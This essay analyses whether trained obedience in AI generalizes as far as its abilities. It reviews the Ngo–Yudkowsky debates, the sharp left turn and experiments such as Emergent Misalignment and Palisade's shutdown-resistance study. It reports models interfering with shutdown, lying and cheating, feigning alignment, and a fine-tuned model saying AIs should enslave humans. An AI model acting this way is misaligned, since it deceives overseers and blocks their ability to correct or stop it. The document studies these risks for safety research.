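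I think that remark identifies an advantage of obedience over most other rules. People can order an obedient AI to make its successor obedient, and it will use its intelligence to do so. A rule against lying doesn't by itself require an AI to make its successor honest. However, an AI may also change through ordinary learning, without anyone ordering or noticing the change, and then the order about successors may never apply.

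Jeremy also worried about loopholes. Even an AI that willingly keeps a rule will look for ways to reach its other goals without breaking it, and will see these as just clever solutions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges the same problem for AIs that have any long-term goals alongside their rules, since they may take the nearest strategy that the rules fail to block.

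Byrnes suggested giving an AI the goal that people keep power continuously, which it would also want its successors to pursue. This AI would have to leave people in charge now, whereas one that wants people to have power eventually might lock them up, gather power for itself and hand it over later. Byrnes called this a toy example. It shows that a goal can be about the state of the world without making people's present control an obstacle.

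Byrnes also wrote in his essay that Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AI to care only about future outcomes by default. Jeremy and another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's writings did not support this claim. Byrnes was not persuaded, but he added a caveat to the essay. The laser argument doesn't depend on an AI caring only about future outcomes, because an AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even if its only goal is to finish a job by this afternoon.

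### The later conversations, and AI since 2021

No one mentioned obedience by name on 14 September. Ngo's closest example was an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky said that an observer might see honour as helping the agent reach a destination, even if the agent doesn't see it that way. Later, in an example closer to rule-following, he said that if a regulation stops someone from making money, the person will look for another way to make it. This is a sensible prediction about someone who wants money and regards the rule as an obstacle, but we can learn little from it about someone whose goal is to follow the rule.

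In a later conversation about scientific reasoning, Ngo and Yudkowsky said more about what they expected AI to do, though they did not return to obedience there either. Yudkowsky thought mathematics was shallower than science. Commenting on Ngo's write-up, he had said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before the world ended, but he was not fine with one designing nanomachines.

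In November 2026 AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no catastrophe came first. If the claim that important tasks require abilities that would also serve dangerous ends implies that an AI this good at mathematics should already have taken over the world, the proof counts against it. But Yudkowsky had made an exception for mathematics, so the proof doesn't show that Ngo was right about science in general. It also doesn't test the laser argument, because a proof can be correct without including any way to deal with people who try to stop it.

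Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling are harder to check. He did not believe that a model with GPT-3's design would match human performance if it were simply enlarged to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers, and largely expected the same of a GPT-5 with the same design but more layers and more training. He could imagine being wrong if 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute turned out to achieve as much as one deep thought an hour.

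Besides adding layers, however, developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for succeeding, as *Foom & Doom 2* describes. The newer models' abilities are therefore not a clean test of scaling alone. They are evidence about how much work requires deep patterns and how soon an AI's plans will stop undercutting themselves. They don't settle whether a plan can be dangerous without a dangerous motive, or whether a strong plan would resist correction, because those claims are about strong plans regardless of how an AI learned to make them.

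Byrnes thinks today's language models get most of their competence from imitating human text, which also gives them human-like habits. He illustrates this with made-up odds of a model producing a difficult proof: 1 in 10^50 before training, 1 in 1,000 after it has learned to predict text, and 30 per cent after all the reinforcement learning. On these figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the odds improve. Byrnes warns that imitation's share could shrink as reinforcement learning grows, and that rewarding success by any means would favour AIs that only act obedient. He cites reports from heavy users in 2025 that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated much more than earlier models. Those reports are anecdotal, and he attributes some of the cheating to faulty training tasks that rewarded it, which developers can fix.

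## Whether trained rules generalize as far as abilities do

Even if developers removed every faulty task from training, an AI's good behaviour might carry over to fewer new situations than its abilities. Yudkowsky suggested this in his comment to Tallinn of 26 September 2021. He imagined a network trained in two ways at once. In one, its operators find a way to detect bad thoughts and adjust the network against them, which he suspected would teach only a shallow pattern. In the other, hard problems teach it deep patterns, including what he called imaginative reasoning, which means finding actions that will work for reasons it has never seen before. He strongly suspected that designing a nanosystem requires this, because it is impractical to simulate that domain perfectly and run a trillion training updates on it. An AI doing such work would be far from its training cases, and the constraint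 against bad thoughts might fail there even though its abilities still worked.

The danger is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations where its trained rules don't. If the abilities failed too, the AI would only produce useless designs. For example, a chemist who learned safety as a list of rules for her old laboratory can take all her skill to a new one, where the list doesn't cover half the equipment.

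Three weeks earlier, Ngo and Yudkowsky had roughly agreed that one way to recognize a shallow pattern is to give the system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. The same test can expose a shallow rule, but a rule that passes may still fail on examples further from the training data.

Yudkowsky was writing about penalties for detected thoughts, which apply only when the detector finds something, and that may be rare. But nearly everything people ask of a chatbot reaches it as an instruction, so its trainers can reward instruction-following in almost every case. This is some reason to expect obedience to generalize further than a ban on certain thoughts.

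### If competence carries over, why not alignment?

A reader raised an obvious objection in the comments under the published transcript. Suppose people train a black box to answer questions such as how to succeed in business. It starts with no knowledge or morals but a great capacity to learn. People reward competent answers while they can understand them, and the answers stay competent even after people no longer can. The reader agreed that this is dangerous, but argued that if people also rewarded aligned answers while they could still understand them, the alignment should carry over too. The reader added that values are complicated, but so is reality, and humans learn both from their surroundings.

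Another reader replied that alignment probably does have a fairly simple core. This reader guessed that human values grow out of fewer than a thousand built-in ingredients, and probably fewer than a hundred, each about as complex as a very crude face detector. But the reader argued that almost any sufficiently complex reward for long-term results will teach competence, while very few will teach alignment. Even when a reward comes close, the process that generates it is likely to be at least as simple and natural to learn as alignment.

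For example, a firm could pay its staff by sales, by customer ratings or by the number of complaints they settle. Any of these schemes would teach the staff to read people and plan ahead. None would reward honesty itself, and each would make a different kind of dishonesty profitable.

The first reader was largely persuaded, and added that messy rewards probably produce an approximation of alignment that works while the learner is weak compared with its teachers but leads to strange behavior once it is powerful. The reader's examples included people who gain power and turn against their society's values, and the reader knew of no natural counterexamples. Parents seem to be one, since they have almost complete power over a newborn and most use it to look after the child. Still, some people behave well only while others can stop them, and AI developers have so far trained systems they could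 switch off.

The reply is stronger against training an AI to share human values in general than against training it to obey. People can often check whether an AI has carried out an instruction, and they can reward this across thousands of unrelated tasks. This gives obedience a better chance than most aims have, but the same training rewards doing whatever scores well just as consistently, so the AI could learn to do that instead.

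### The sharp left turn

Soares gave the best-known version of this asymmetry in a 2022 post. He expected that some team's AI would at some point start to generalize well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for the tasks that took the most skill. Its alignment, he expected, would not generalize along with its abilities, and he called this the "sharp left turn". He noted that it doesn't require an AI that can rewrite itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

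Soares's explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple logical structure behind them, much as arithmetic underlies what happens when people pool their bags of apples. The lessons don't determine the goal of the thinking, which he calls "a free parameter", and he sees nothing comparably strong that would pull that goal towards what people want. He also expected an AI's reasons to keep running to work against any training to accept shutdown.

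Soares imagined a team called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training. It still avoids fooling itself into thinking that bad situations are unlikely, because this is part of reasoning well, but its training to let the operators shut it down stops working.

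OpenMind's training is close to what Ngo had proposed, and it shows a gap in the argument about the free parameter. Besides sharing methods of thinking, the tasks all give the AI an objective in English from its operators and reward it for pursuing that objective. "Do what the operators asked" is therefore a lesson in every task, just as "check your beliefs" is. Soares would presumably answer that other aims are consistent with the same training record. He relies mainly on the comparison with evolution to show that a learner may well settle on one of those aims.

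*AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in the same month, contains an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs. If it is wrong about how steel bends, for example, its bridge will collapse. Nothing similar corrects an aim that matches the reward on the test cases but departs from it elsewhere. An AI that wants good ratings rather than obedience can keep building good bridges without seeing any evidence that its aim is wrong. Only people can correct it, and only if they notice the problem while they can still change the AI.

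Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that obeyed with a few odd exceptions might well meet that standard, so his argument works only if the trained constraint fails badly.

Soares considered whether his view was unfalsifiable. He replied that he was naming in advance some findings that he would not count against it, such as language models handling moral questions as well as other questions. He expected AIs to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could, possibly, seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a turn. He acknowledged that this was inconvenient, because people who doubt him are likely to go on doubting until it is too late. If Soares and his critics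 both expect current systems to behave well, seeing them do so gives neither side much reason to change its view.

### The case against the asymmetry

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery over many generations, while each person learned a great deal within one lifetime. For most of human history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once culture let people pass on what they knew, human abilities grew far too quickly for evolution to adjust human motives to match. Language models don't lose what they learn in this way, and their training text already contains much of human culture. So Pope saw no similar body of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly begin to use.

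This is a good reason not to expect a sudden leap just because humans made one. It is not a reply to the point about rewards, which would apply equally if abilities grew gradually.

Later that year Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers have a great advantage over evolution, and over parents, because they can read and adjust every parameter of a network. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replied that trusting such methods without understanding the network was like pointing out that squirrels trained to reproduce do it well. It also predicted that research into how networks work would help people make AI more capable before it helped them align it. Pope answered that the reply had missed the point, because access to the parameters makes training more precise whether or not anyone understands what they do. He also thought evolution and machine learning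 differed too much for anyone to predict one from the other.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the reverse, partly on the grounds that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people can usually tell whether an imagined situation would be good long before they can bring it about. An AI's sense of what is good should therefore generalize further than its ability to act.

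This is plausible for judgement, but the asymmetry is about motives. Soares remarked that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its user meant and still want something else. Obedience is a partial exception, because if training has already given an AI the goal of doing what people mean, understanding them better makes it more obedient.

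Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write summaries cost only thousands. If the first stage supplies the knowledge and the second only has to direct it, alignment might remain a small addition even as systems become more capable. But the low cost also shows that a model is easy to redirect, so later training could redirect it again.

A commenter on the published exchange with Tallinn wrote that most AI safety researchers don't accept that every method people are likely to find for making an AI corrigible will fail suddenly as the AI becomes more intelligent. According to the commenter, these researchers either haven't heard Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism or aren't convinced by them. They would test their methods on weak systems and keep testing as they scaled up. The commenter cited no survey, but the comment reasonably describes the alternative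 to Yudkowsky's view.

A worthless method can pass this kind of test by luck. If researchers try 20 such methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. New tests will expose most of these lucky methods, but not a method that works on every system weak enough to test safely and fails on stronger ones.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* proposes a way to manage this last step. Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, then use what they learn to predict how it will behave elsewhere. The plan works only if the AI doesn't distort the evidence by pretending to be aligned, and if people can supervise work they could not do themselves. The essay calls the second condition a key open question. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers a related worry, that training leaves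 an AI with a mix of strange drives that earned high rewards but would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. The essay presents this worry as serious but less alarming than Yudkowsky thinks.

### Instruction-following beyond the training data

Some of the earliest evidence came from InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on sample answers written by about 40 contractors, then on the contractors' ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the trained model to the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

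More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English, and little of it concerned computer code. InstructGPT nevertheless often answered questions about code and followed instructions in other languages, though it sometimes replied in English. Instruction-following was therefore not a very shallow pattern by the test that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. When people explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 had, so instruction-following carried over even where the model's makers might have preferred that it didn't.

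InstructGPT's record favours Ngo. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of French and code, so the new training only had to connect instructions to things the model could already do. A much stronger AI would have to obey in situations that no human text describes. The record also doesn't rule out a model whose only goal is to please its raters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

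Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a small amount of bad training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security hole and no warning. Then they asked it about other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

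In one comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. This time the broad change did not appear. The change therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not simply on a learned link between bad code and bad opinions.

This result is hard to reconcile with any general rule that training on conduct teaches only shallow patterns. Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted it and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. His reason was that it suggested good qualities were becoming tangled up with one another inside the model. If so, training an AI to be good in one respect might make it better in others.

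The experiment is less encouraging about how long obedience would last. Training on 6,000 examples partly undid GPT-4o's good behaviour, which OpenAI had put far more work into, but left the model able to program. The result may also depend on how language models learn. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is often a bad person in other ways, and a model trained on that writing learns the connection. If imitation plays a smaller part in later systems, as Byrnes warned it could, those systems might not link good qualities in the same way.

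### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a particular test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. The model had learned how to behave in only one sort of situation, which is much what Yudkowsky would have expected.

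Other training generalized further. After the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is very different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Alignment training seems able to teach either shallow or deep patterns, depending on what the examples have in common. Examples that give reasons may work better because the same reason applies to many situations that otherwise look different.

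That is good news for alignment generally but a problem for obedience, because a model that has learned why it should behave well can use those reasons to decide that it should refuse an instruction. People would often want it to refuse, but an AI that follows instructions only when it agrees with them isn't obedient in Ngo's sense. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen in a system much better at reasoning than its teachers, which might find flaws in the reasons they gave it.

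In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey reported for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This favours Yudkowsky, and it carries some weight because it comes from a laboratory that has reason to want the training to work. However, the report summarizes experience and does not measure how far abilities spread from comparable training, so it cannot show that abilities generalize further than trained rules. The failures it describes are also ones that the developers noticed.

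### Instructions to allow a shutdown

A more direct test of obedience is to give an AI a task and tell it to let people stop it before it finishes. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, did this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete a simple task, even when explicitly told not to. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 per cent of trials.

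The rate depended heavily on the wording, including how clearly and firmly the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown. Oddly, models were less likely to comply when this instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The result counts against the idea that the training of the time had made obedience a strong constraint, because the task was easy and the instruction was plain.

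It is weaker evidence that the models wanted to survive. They were told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and a model that gave too much weight to the first instruction would have behaved the same way. Developers may be able to correct that by training models on which instruction takes priority. The researchers could see any interference and restart the machine afterwards, so no model that complied in these trials had the chance to prevent a shutdown permanently.
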